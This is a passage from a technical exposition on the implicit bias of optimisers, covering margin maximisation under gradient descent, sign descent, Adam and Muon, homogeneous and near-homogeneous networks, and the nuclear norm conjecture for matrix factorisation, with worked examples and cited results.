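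Alignment in Bao's simulations was much faster. On two-dimensional datasets of 50 points with a margin of 0.1, gradient descent reached a cosine of $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ after 39 steps and 0.999 after 195. With a margin of 0.5, it needed 20 and 115 steps. But these runs started with weights almost at zero and used a step size of about 0.001, so after 195 steps the weights had moved by at most about 0.2 and the loss had barely changed. All examples still had nearly equal coefficients in the gradient, and the weights pointed towards the average example. The simulations therefore show mainly that the average example lay close to the max-margin direction in those datasets, and do not show that the nearest points came to dominate the gradient.

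When the average example doesn't point in the max-margin direction, neither do the weights early in training. In the worked example, the weights started 37° away from that direction. Most of this angle was gone by $t = 10$, and the rest shrank at the logarithmic rate.

The bound from Ji and Telgarsky's argument is more usable because its quantities can be measured during training. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, the classifier has at least half the maximum margin once $\|w\|$ reaches $2\log n/\gamma$. By then the average loss is at most $1/n^2$, which for 50,000 examples is $4 \times 10^{-10}$. A classifier may reach a good margin well before then, but the theory does not guarantee it. If training stops earlier, points far from the boundary may still affect the direction of the weights, although they do not affect the limiting direction.

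## Margins under other optimisers and in deep networks

The margin of the last section divides by the Euclidean length of the weights. Any other norm $\|w\|$ can take its place in

$$\min_n \frac{w \cdot x_n}{\|w\|},$$

and each choice gives a different margin, usually with a different best separator. Besides the Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm, two common choices are the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute weight. Each margin is still a distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm measures that distance by the largest change in any one feature, and dividing by the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures it by the sum of the changes over all features.

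### Steepest descent in a general norm

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. For a given norm and step size $\eta$, steepest descent takes the step $v$ that minimises

$$\nabla L(w) \cdot v + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|v\|^2.$$

The first term is the predicted change in the loss, and the second penalises the length of the step. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the best step points directly against the gradient. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the best step changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which is coordinate descent. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the penalty depends only on the largest change, so the best step is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its slope.

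If the only training example, multiplied by its label, is $(2, 1)$, every gradient is a negative multiple of $(2, 1)$. Starting from zero, each method therefore moves in one fixed direction.

| Method | Norm | Direction | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_1$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\ell_2$ | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Coordinate descent | $\ell_1$ | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
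| Sign descent | $\ell_\infty$ | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 1.5 | 3 |

Each method achieves the largest margin in its own norm. The separators also classify some new inputs differently. For example, gradient descent and coordinate descent put $(1, -1.5)$ in the positive class, while sign descent puts it in the negative class.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent on the exponential loss, in any norm, converges to the largest possible margin in that norm. This holds for any separable dataset and any starting point, provided that the steps are small enough. For infinitely small steps starting from zero, Ji and Telgarsky's argument applies almost unchanged, so the margin is again within $\log n/\|w\|$ of its maximum $\gamma$, where $\|w\|$ and $\gamma$ are now defined by the chosen norm.

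AdaBoost, a classical method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, is coordinate descent on the exponential loss. The limit on the step size matters here because, if each step instead lowers the loss as far as the chosen coordinate allows, the steps can become infinite and the weights can end up in a direction that does not maximise the $\ell_1$ margin.

No equally general rule holds for the squared loss. Gunasekar and colleagues give a two-example regression problem on which steepest descent in the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm does not converge to the solution with the smallest $\ell_{4/3}$ norm, even with infinitely small steps.

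### Adam and Muon

Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, keeps running averages $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of the squared gradient, and updates each weight separately:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}.$$

When the gradient changes slowly, Adam's $m$ is close to the gradient and $\sqrt v$ is close to its absolute value, so each step moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, as in sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in 2024 that Adam reaches the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin in linear classification if every step uses the full training set.

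Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices. It factors an averaged gradient as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and moves along $UV^\top$, which sets every positive singular value to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, proved that Muon in this idealised form maximises the spectral-norm margin of a linear classifier. If we replace the example above with the diagonal matrix with entries $(2, 1)$, gradient descent moves along that matrix, while Muon moves along the identity matrix.

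AdaGrad, an adaptive method and forerunner of Adam, has no such rule. It divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that this sum stays bounded on separable data, so the early gradients keep affecting the updates. The limiting direction can therefore depend on the starting point and the step size.

The results for Adam leave out a small constant $\varepsilon$ that implementations add to the denominator to avoid division by zero. On separable data the gradient tends to zero, so $\varepsilon$ eventually outweighs the rest of the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Wang and co-workers kept the constant in 2021 and so found an $\ell_2$ bias. Later authors drop it because it is usually negligible throughout an actual training run.

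### Adam on one example at a time

Most training uses small batches. Stochastic gradient descent with suitable steps finds the same $\ell_2$ max-margin separator in the limit as full-batch gradient descent. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, showed that small batches can greatly change the limit for Adam.

Full-batch and per-sample Adam differ because they square and add in a different order. If two examples push the weights by $(3, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$, the sum is $(4, 2)$. Full-batch Adam squares this sum, so its denominator is proportional to $(4, 2)$ and its step points along $(1, 1)$. Per-sample Adam squares each push separately. If it averages these squares over many steps, both entries of its denominator are proportional to $\sqrt{9 + 1}$, so the division changes only the length of the step. Over one pass through the data, the weights then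 move roughly along $(4, 2)$, as they would under gradient descent.

The cancellation is complete when all features within each example have the same absolute value. For such data, Baek and colleagues proved that per-sample Adam converges to the $\ell_2$ max-margin direction. The theorem assumes a linear model, separable data, the logistic or exponential loss, $\varepsilon = 0$, and a fixed cyclic order of examples. It also assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the step size shrinks like $t^{-a}$ with $\tfrac23 < a \le 1$, and that the decay rate $\beta_1$ of the gradient average does not exceed the rate $\beta_2$ of the squared-gradient average.

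They tested the result on four folded points:

$$(1,1,1,1),\quad (2,2,2,-2),\quad (3,3,-3,-3),\quad (4,-4,4,-4).$$

The $\ell_2$ max-margin separator of these points is proportional to $(19, 13, 11, 5)$. Its $\ell_\infty$ margin is 2.53, while $(8, 8, 7, 1)$ achieves the maximum of 3. In the experiment, per-sample Adam converged to the $\ell_2$ max-margin direction and full-batch Adam converged to an $\ell_\infty$ max-margin direction.

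On other data the limit can be different again. For $\beta_2$ close to 1, Baek and colleagues describe it as the separator that minimises $\sum_i M_i w_i^2$ while keeping every $w \cdot x_n \ge 1$, where

$$M_i = \sqrt{\sum_n c_n^2\, x_{n,i}^2}$$

and $c_n$ is the share of example $n$ in the solution's support vectors. The solution depends on the norm and the norm on the solution, so the limit is a fixed point. If there is only one support vector, $M_i = |x_i|$ and all weights have the same absolute value, which is the $\ell_\infty$ solution. On ten random Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, per-sample Adam converged to the predicted fixed point, which was neither the $\ell_2$ nor the $\ell_\infty$ separator. This general description rests on a simplified version of the algorithm and assumes that its direction converges and that the support vectors are linearly independent.

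Sign descent without momentum is even more sensitive to small batches. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives an example with two data points, which become $(1, -\epsilon)$ and $(-\epsilon, 1)$ after multiplying each input by its label, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The direction $(1, 1)$ separates them, and full-batch sign descent finds it immediately. With a batch size of one, however, every step is in the direction $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. Whatever the step sizes, the weights stay on the line through these two directions, and no point on that line classifies both examples correctly.

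Momentum helps because it averages gradients before taking signs. With $m$ batches per pass and inputs of $\ell_1$ norm at most $R$, Li and colleagues guarantee a limiting margin of at least

$$\gamma - 2(1-\beta_1)\,m(m^2-1)R.$$

For ten batches and $\gamma = R/10$, this is positive only if $\beta_1$ exceeds 0.99995. The bound seems loose, since $\beta_1 = 0.99$ was enough for the $\ell_2$ version of the method in their ten-batch experiment. They also prove that variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient with a full gradient computed once per pass, restores the exact full-batch margin at every batch size.

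### Muon with approximate orthogonalisation

Muon can lose its spectral bias even with full batches, because implementations do not compute $UV^\top$ exactly. They divide the gradient $G$ by $\|G\|_F + \varepsilon$, where $\|G\|_F$ is its Frobenius norm, and then apply the polynomial

$$p(s) = 3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$$

to the singular values five times. These rounds, known as Newton–Schulz iterations, bring singular values of ordinary size close to 1.

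In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) examined the case where the gradient becomes much smaller than $\varepsilon$. The normalised singular values are then so small that only the first term of the polynomial matters. Five rounds multiply all of them by the same factor, $3.4445^5 \approx 485$, so the update is a gradient descent step. The deviations from gradient descent sum to a finite amount over the rest of training, so they cannot change the limiting direction, which is the Frobenius-norm ($\ell_2$) max-margin separator. For the matrix with diagonal $(2, 1)$, the ratio of the two diagonal weights tends to 2 instead of 1.

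The theorem covers full-batch linear classification on separable data with a fixed number of rounds, a fixed positive $\varepsilon$ and a small constant step size. It extends to momentum for the logistic loss. At the default $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the change comes very late, because the update is close to a gradient step only when the gradient's norm is well below $10^{-7}/485$, or about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. For the logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, the theorem also requires a step size below about $8 \times 10^{-10}$. The theorem therefore describes the eventual limit and gives little information about which margin Muon favours in a run of ordinary length. Wu and colleagues made the transition visible in experiments by using larger values of $\varepsilon$, such as $10^{-3}$.

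Removing $\varepsilon$ alone does not restore the spectral bias. With five rounds and $\varepsilon = 0$, the diagonal weights in the example settle at a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75, which maximises neither margin. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by using a different polynomial, $\tfrac32 s - \tfrac12 s^3$, and increasing the number of rounds with the logarithm of training time. Their proof uses the exponential loss and steps that shrink like $1/t$. After a million steps, their schedule uses 69 rounds instead of five.

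### The margin of a homogeneous network

In a deep network, multiplying the weights by a constant changes the output by more than that constant. A network $f(\theta; x)$ with weights $\theta$ is homogeneous of order $k$ if

$$f(c\theta; x) = c^k f(\theta; x) \quad \text{for all } c > 0.$$

A ReLU network with $k$ layers and no bias terms (constants added inside a layer) has this property. For example, doubling all the weights of a two-layer network multiplies its output by four. As in the linear case, the length of $\theta$ does not affect the predicted class.

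Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, write $q_i = y_i f(\theta; x_i)$ for the output on example $i$ times its label, and define two versions of the margin:

$$\bar\gamma = \frac{\min_i q_i}{\|\theta\|^k}, \qquad \tilde\gamma = \frac{\log(1/L)}{\|\theta\|^k}, \qquad L = \sum_i e^{-q_i}.$$

The smoothed margin $\tilde\gamma$ lies between $\bar\gamma - \log n/\|\theta\|^k$ and the normalised margin $\bar\gamma$, so the two margins agree in the limit of large weights. The normalised margin can fall briefly during training, but Lyu and Li proved that under gradient flow $\tilde\gamma$ never falls once the loss $L$ is below 1, when the network already classifies every training example correctly. For the logistic loss, the threshold is $\log 2$.

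The proof compares how fast the numerator and the denominator of $\tilde\gamma$ grow. Let $\rho = \|\theta\|$. Differentiating the definition of homogeneity with respect to $c$ gives $\theta \cdot \nabla q_i = kq_i$, and every $q_i$ is at least $\log(1/L)$. So

$$\rho\dot\rho = \theta \cdot \dot\theta = k\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i \ge k\,L\log(1/L).$$

The loss falls at the rate $-\dot L = \|\dot\theta\|^2$, which is at least $\dot\rho^2$ because $\dot\rho$ is only the part of the motion that lengthens $\theta$. Together these give

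$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1L = \frac{-\dot L}{L\log(1/L)} \ge \frac{k\dot\rho^2}{\rho\dot\rho} = \frac{d}{dt}\log\rho^k.$$

The numerator grows at least as fast as the denominator, in proportion. Changing the direction of $\theta$ adds to $-\dot L$ but not to $\dot\rho$, so $\tilde\gamma$ strictly increases whenever the direction changes.

The weights grow like $(\log t)^{1/k}$, even more slowly than in the linear case. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on the MNIST handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs with a constant step size and reached a normalised margin of about 0.00018. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised this to about 0.0012. Longer training also made the network more robust to small changes in the images.

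### KKT points that do not maximise the margin

A rising margin need not reach its maximum. Maximising $\bar\gamma$ is equivalent to the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of the direction of $\theta$ is the direction of a KKT point of this problem. Ji and Telgarsky showed in 2020 that the direction converges under gradient flow for practically all homogeneous architectures. In the linear case the constraints are convex, so the KKT conditions guarantee a maximum margin. In a deep network the constraints are not convex, so a KKT point may not maximise the margin, just as a point of zero gradient in ordinary minimisation may be a saddle or something else rather than a minimum.

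Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, found a counterexample with two training points and two hidden neurons. Both points, $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, have positive labels, and the network is

$$f(x) = v_1\max(0, w_1 \cdot x) + v_2\max(0, w_2 \cdot x).$$

Suppose that at the start $v_1$ is positive, the first neuron is active on both points and the second on neither. The second neuron then has zero gradient and never changes. The first must fit both points alone, and since their horizontal parts cancel, it turns towards the vertical. The limit is the direction of the KKT point

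$$w_1 = (0, 2), \quad v_1 = 2, \quad w_2 = (0, 0), \quad v_2 = 0,$$

which has $\|\theta\|^2 = 8$ and outputs exactly 1 on both points.

The total squared norm is much smaller if each neuron fits a single training point. A neuron aligned with a point $x$ can output 1 with a squared norm of only $2/\|x\|$, so two such neurons need 3.88 in total. The normalised margin is then 0.258, about twice the 0.125 that gradient flow reaches.

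The KKT point is not even a local optimum. Changing the product $v_1w_1$ from $(0, 4)$ to $(a, 4 - 4a)$, for a small positive $a$, keeps the first neuron's output on the first point at 1 and lowers the neuron's squared norm by about $8a$, but leaves its output on the second point $2a too small. The second neuron can make up the difference by adding only $3.88a$ to the squared norm, so the total still falls. Gradient flow cannot make this change because the second neuron receives no gradient.

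Vardi and colleagues note that standard random initialisations produce such a start with constant probability, and that the example still holds if the data change slightly. If the two points lie in almost opposite directions, the norm that gradient flow reaches can exceed the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. The example relies on a neuron that is inactive on every training point, but Vardi and colleagues also construct a case with four neurons in which every neuron has non-zero weights and the limit is still not a local optimum.

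They also prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth converge to the global maximum margin if training brings the loss below 1. In a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, the limit is a local optimum, though not necessarily a global one, if no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training point.

### Other optimisers and non-homogeneous networks

The choice of norm matters in deep networks too. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2026) extends Lyu and Li's theorem to steepest descent in any norm, with infinitely small steps. Once a homogeneous network classifies all its training data correctly, a smoothed form of the margin in the optimiser's norm starts to grow. Every limit of the weights' direction is a KKT point of the corresponding margin-maximisation problem.

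Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, added momentum to the analysis. They show that with a suitably decaying learning rate, the averaged gradient eventually gives nearly the same step as the current gradient. Adam is then biased towards KKT points for the $\ell_\infty$ margin, and Muon towards KKT points for a margin that divides by the largest spectral norm of any layer. The proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin, and it leaves out Adam's $\varepsilon$ and Muon's approximate orthogonalisation. The main results also require a smooth network, which excludes ReLU but allows activations such as squared ReLU.

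Many practical networks are not homogeneous. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, producing sums such as $w \cdot x + a\max(0, w \cdot x)$. Doubling the weights $w$ and $a$ doubles the first term and quadruples the second. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the highest-order term dominates as the weights grow. They call a network near-homogeneous if, roughly, its output differs from a homogeneous function $f_H$ by at most a lower-order polynomial $p(\|\theta\|)$.

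Their theorem applies once the average loss over the $n$ examples satisfies

$$L < \frac1n e^{-p(\|\theta\|)}.$$

Every $q_i$ then exceeds $p(\|\theta\|)$, so the lower-order terms alone cannot produce the correct classifications, and $f_H$ must also classify the training data correctly. From then on, a modified margin increases and the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also smooth enough, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for $f_H$. The result also holds for gradient descent with any constant step size if the network is twice differentiable and the loss first becomes small enough relative to that step size.

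Near-homogeneity holds for networks with bias terms, residual connections and common smooth activation functions, including ResNet image classifiers without batch normalisation. It fails for normalisation layers and softmax attention, so the theorem does not cover standard transformers, which most language models use. Cai and colleagues prove that gradient descent from zero reaches the required loss in one two-layer residual network on symmetric, separable data. It remains an assumption that training reaches the required loss in most other architectures.

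## Matrix factorisation and the nuclear norm conjecture

For a linear model with the squared loss, gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit of least Euclidean norm. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that when gradient descent trains the factors of a matrix, it finds the fit of least nuclear norm.

### Training a matrix through its factor

The unknown is an $n \times n$ matrix $X$ that is positive semidefinite, meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. The data are $m$ linear measurements

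$$y_i = \langle A_i, X\rangle,$$

where the $A_i$ are known symmetric matrices and $\langle A, X\rangle$ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the products. In matrix completion, each $A_i$ picks out one entry and its mirror image. The number of measurements is far below the $n(n+1)/2$ free entries of $X$, so many matrices fit.

Every $n \times n$ positive semidefinite matrix $X$ can be written as $UU^\top$, where $U$ is also $n \times n$, so training $U$ instead of $X$ rules out no solution and does not limit the rank. The singular values of $X$ are its eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm equals its trace. The setting also covers rectangular matrices $UV^\top$, since each can be treated as a block of a larger positive semidefinite matrix.

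Let $r_i = \langle A_i, X\rangle - y_i$ be the error on measurement $i$, let $R = \sum_i r_iA_i$, and take the loss $\tfrac14\sum_i r_i^2$. Gradient descent directly on $X$ moves along $-R$. When started from zero, it converges to the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm.

For gradient flow on $U$, note that a small change $dU$ changes $X$ by $dU\,U^\top + U\,dU^\top$ and the loss by $\langle RU, dU\rangle$. So

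$$\dot U = -RU, \qquad \dot X = \dot U U^\top + U\dot U^\top = -RX - XR.$$

The second equation does not contain $U$, so every factorisation of the same starting matrix gives the same path. But the velocity depends on $X$ as well as on the errors. $X$ changes slowly in directions where it is small, and at $X = 0$ it does not change, so training has to start from a small non-zero matrix.

### The 2017 experiments

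Gunasekar and colleagues generated 50-by-50 target matrices and tried to reconstruct them from random measurements. One target had rank 2, and another had full rank with singular values that fell as $k^{-1.5}$. For both, they used $m = 3nr = 300$ measurements, with $r = 2$, to recover 1,275 free entries. In a third setting they used only $nr/4 = 25$ measurements, too few to determine even a rank-2 matrix.

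With $\|U_0\|_F = 10^{-4}$ and a fixed step size of $10^{-3}$, gradient descent on a full-sized $U$ reconstructed the first two targets well, and the nuclear norm of its solutions was almost equal to the minimum. Gradient descent on $X$, with a projection that kept $X$ positive semidefinite, fitted the same measurements but did not recover the targets. Even with 25 measurements, where no method could recover the target, training $U$ gave a lower nuclear norm than training $X$.

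With other starting norms and step-size rules, gradient descent reached other exact fits, whose nuclear norms were not always close to the minimum. Limiting $U$ to fewer than 50 columns did not guarantee a good result either. When gradient descent on such a $U$ started from the solution found by training $X$, it reached a fit that obeyed the rank limit but reconstructed the target badly.

They also searched small problems exhaustively. A symmetric 3-by-3 matrix has six distinct entries, so there are 15 ways to observe four of them. With ten possible values for each observed entry, this gave 150,000 problems, and they dropped those that had no positive semidefinite completion. When gradient descent started from norms of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, its solutions exceeded the minimum nuclear norm by no more than possible numerical error. When it started from a norm of 1, its solutions matched the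 minimum less closely.

On real data the match was looser. For about 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the three solutions compared as follows.

| Solution | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Least nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

The factorised model had a nuclear norm 6% above the minimum and predicted held-out ratings slightly better than the minimum-norm solution. This run only coarsely approximated gradient flow, so it could not test the conjecture precisely. It did show that the solution with the lower nuclear norm need not have the lower test error.

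### The conjecture and its order of limits

Let $X_t$ follow the gradient flow from $X_0 = \alpha X_{\text{init}}$, where $X_{\text{init}}$ is any full-rank positive semidefinite matrix, and define

$$\hat X = \lim_{\alpha \to 0}\;\lim_{t \to \infty} X_t.$$

The conjecture states that if $\hat X$ exists and fits every measurement exactly, then

$$\hat X \in \arg\min_{X \succeq 0} \|X\|_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle A_i, X\rangle = y_i \text{ for all } i,$$

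where $\|X\|_*$ is the nuclear norm and $X \succeq 0$ means that $X$ is positive semidefinite.

Training time goes to infinity first, and then the starting scale goes to zero. In the opposite order the limit would always be zero, because at any fixed time $X$ is still close to zero if the starting scale is small enough. The start must have full rank because the flow multiplies $U_0$ by an invertible matrix, which never changes the rank of $X$ in finite time. $X$ could not reach a fit of higher rank from a low-rank start, but it can approach a low-rank fit from a full-rank start as some eigenvalues become negligible relative to the others.

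### Squared parameters and the $\ell_1$ norm

The conjecture is easiest to check when the starting matrix and all the $A_i$ are diagonal. Then $X$ stays diagonal, and each diagonal entry is a weight $w_k = u_k^2$. The problem becomes linear regression with squared parameters, and the nuclear norm is the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights.

Return to the single equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$, with error $r = w_1 + 2w_2 - 1$. The flow is

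$$\dot w_1 = -2r\,w_1, \qquad \dot w_2 = -4r\,w_2.$$

If both weights start at $\alpha$, then $w_1 = \alpha e^s$ and $w_2 = \alpha e^{2s}$, where $s$ is $-2$ times the integral of the error over time. Eliminating $s$ gives

$$w_2 = \frac{w_1^2}{\alpha}.$$

Training follows this parabola until it meets the line of solutions. For small $\alpha$ they meet near $w_1 = \sqrt{\alpha/2}$.

| Starting value $\alpha$ | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ | Sum |
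|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.466 | 0.534 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0070 | 0.4965 | 0.5035 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0007 | 0.4996 | 0.5004 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The limit is again the non-negative solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. A smaller initialisation lengthens the growth phase and increases the final ratio between the weights.

If the two inputs are nearly equal, the initialisation must be far smaller for training to approach the least-$\ell_1$ solution. For $w_1 + 1.1w_2 = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, training ends at about $(0.29, 0.64)$, while the least-$\ell_1$ solution is $(0, 0.91)$. For the second weight to be 100 times as large as the first, $\alpha$ must be about $10^{-22}$. But the $\ell_1$ norm at $\alpha = 0.0001$ is already within 3% of the minimum, so a nearly minimal norm is weak evidence that training has found the minimiser.

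An exact description for every $\alpha$ comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*. With squared parameters, gradient flow is equivalent to mirror flow, a variant of gradient flow that measures distance with a convex function other than the squared Euclidean norm. Here that function is the negative entropy $\sum_k w_k(\log w_k - 1)$. From a start with all weights at $\alpha$, the flow reaches the exact fit that minimises

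$$\sum_k w_k(\log w_k - 1) + \log\frac1\alpha\,\sum_k w_k.$$

The second term is the $\ell_1$ norm times a constant that grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, so this term dominates when $\alpha$ is small. Li, Wang and colleagues also proved that the weights converge in this setting, which earlier papers had assumed.

The proof resembles the Pythagoras argument for least squares. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, show that the entropy-based distance from the current weights to an exact fit shrinks at the same rate for every exact fit. At the end of training, the distance to the fit that the flow reached is zero, and no other distance is negative. That fit must therefore have been the closest at the start.

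They also bound the error at a finite starting value. If $Q$ is the smallest possible $\ell_1$ norm and there are $d$ weights, the relative excess over $Q$ is at most

$$\frac{\log d}{\log(Q/(d\alpha))},$$

provided that $d\alpha < Q$. In the first example with $\alpha = 0.0001$, the bound is 8.9% and the actual excess 0.7%. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, halving it means roughly squaring the starting value.

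Unlike a single square, a difference of two squares, $w_k = u_k^2 - v_k^2$, can produce negative weights, and it has the same $\ell_1$ bias when the initialisation is small. Woodworth and co-workers showed in 2020 that the bias returns to the ordinary $\ell_2$ norm when the initialisation is very large. A least-$\ell_1$ solution tends to have many zero weights, so a small initialisation helps when only a few inputs matter.

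With products of three or more parameters, the relative sizes of the starting values matter, however small they all are. If $w_k = u_k^3$ in the first example and $u$ starts at $(3s, s)$, growth is faster than exponential, and each $u_k$ would become infinite after a time inversely proportional to its starting value and its input. This time is proportional to $1/(3s)$ for the first weight and $1/(2s)$ for the second, so the first grows first and the limit is $(1, 0)$. With squares, the same threefold ratio between starting values has no effect in the limit, and the flow still ends at $(0, \tfrac12)$. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove a general version in which the limit minimises a weighted $\ell_1$ norm. For three or more factors, the weights depend on the direction of the starting point.

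### The proof for commuting measurements

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture when training starts at $\alpha I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the matrices $A_i$ commute, meaning $A_iA_j = A_jA_i$ for every pair. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$. All the $A_i$ are diagonal in this basis, so the argument for squared parameters applies.

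Let $s_i(t) = -\int_0^t r_i$ be minus the accumulated error on measurement $i$. The solution of the flow is

$$X_t = \alpha\exp\left(2\sum_i s_i(t)A_i\right).$$

Differentiating gives $\dot X = -2RX$, and because $R$ and $X$ commute, this equals $-RX - XR$.

Let $a_{ik}$ be the eigenvalue of $A_i$ for $v_k$, and $x_k$ the corresponding eigenvalue of $X$ at the end of training. Define $\nu_i = 2s_i(\infty)/\log(1/\alpha)$. Taking logarithms,

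$$\log x_k = \log\frac1\alpha\left(\sum_i \nu_ia_{ik} - 1\right).$$

Now let $\alpha$ shrink, so that $\log(1/\alpha)$ goes to infinity. If $x_k$ approaches a positive number, the bracket must go to zero. If $x_k$ goes to zero, its logarithm is eventually negative, so the bracket is negative. Suppose that the $\nu_i$ converge and let $N = \sum_i\nu_iA_i$ in the limit. No eigenvalue of $N$ then exceeds 1, and those in the directions where $\hat X$ is non-zero equal 1:

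$$N \preceq I, \qquad (I - N)\hat X = 0.$$

Together with the exact fit and $\hat X \succeq 0$, these are the KKT conditions for the least nuclear norm. The problem is convex, so they guarantee the optimum. For any other positive semidefinite fit $X$,

$$\operatorname{tr}X \ge \langle N, X\rangle = \sum_i\nu_iy_i = \langle N, \hat X\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\hat X.$$

In the example, $\nu = \tfrac12$ and $N$ is diagonal with entries $(\tfrac12, 1)$. Only the second entry reaches 1, so only the second weight can be positive.

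The argument does not depend on the values of the errors over time. Any history of errors that ends in an exact fit leads to the same conclusion, so the argument also applies to training that uses only some of the measurements at each moment. It does not carry over to finite steps, however. In linear regression, a step of any length stays in the flat span of the inputs. Here the matrices $\alpha\exp(2\sum_i s_iA_i)$ form a curved surface, and a finite step leaves it, so the step size and momentum can affect the final fit.

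Commuting measurements are also a very special case. Chou and colleagues point out that at most $n$ linearly independent measurement matrices can commute, while identifying even a rank-one $n \times n$ matrix takes at least $2n - 1$ measurements. Commuting measurements depend only on the diagonal of $X$ in their shared eigenbasis.

Suppose the target is the 50-by-50 matrix of ones and the measurements are its diagonal entries. Gradient flow started from $\alpha I$ ends at the identity, which has rank 50, although the target has rank 1. This agrees with the theorem, because every fit has trace 50 and so the same nuclear norm, but the solution predicts 0 for every off-diagonal entry, where the target has 1.

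### Measurements that do not commute

Ordinary matrix completion already violates the assumption. To observe the top left entry of a 2-by-2 matrix and the entry next to it, take

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product $A_1A_2$ has its only non-zero entry at the top right, and $A_2A_1$ has it at the bottom left.

The exponential formula then fails because $e^{A_1}e^{A_2}$ differs from $e^{A_1 + A_2}$. The solution becomes a long product of small exponentials whose order matters, so the accumulated errors $s_i$ no longer determine $X_t$. Four short moves of length $\varepsilon$, driven by $A_1$, $A_2$, $-A_1$ and $-A_2$ in turn, leave a displacement of order $\varepsilon^2$ from the starting point in the direction of the commutator $A_1A_2 - A_2A_1$. Repeating the four moves about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times produces a sizeable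 displacement in a direction that the KKT conditions do not allow. Gunasekar and colleagues note that, even with two measurements, a sufficiently erratic sequence of errors could generally steer $X$ close to any positive semidefinite matrix.

A proof for the general case therefore has to use the errors that training produces. Gunasekar and colleagues expected these errors to vary smoothly enough for the commutator terms to become negligible as the initialisation shrinks, and their numerical tests supported this. But Li, Wang and colleagues showed that, for some starting points and time-varying losses, no mirror flow reproduces gradient flow on $UU^\top$, so the mirror-flow method cannot provide the proof.

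Wu and Rebeschini (2021) proved in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent* that mirror descent applied directly to $X$, with suitable distance functions, converges to a fit that minimises a quantity closely related to the nuclear norm, whether or not the measurements commute. When the measurements commute, factorised gradient descent approximates this method, which helps to explain why that case is well behaved.

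### Recovery from enough random measurements

Another way to avoid the commuting assumption is to require measurements that are informative about every low-rank matrix. They satisfy the restricted isometry property of rank $r$ with constant $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|X\|_F^2 \le \frac1m\sum_i\langle A_i, X\rangle^2 \le (1+\delta)\|X\|_F^2$$

for every $X$ of rank at most $r$. No low-rank matrix is then close to invisible. If the property holds for rank $2r$ with $\delta < 1$, two different matrices of rank $r$ cannot agree on all measurements, because their difference has rank at most $2r$. Random Gaussian measurements have the property with high probability once there are enough of them. Matrix completion lacks it, since a matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved gives zero on every measurement.

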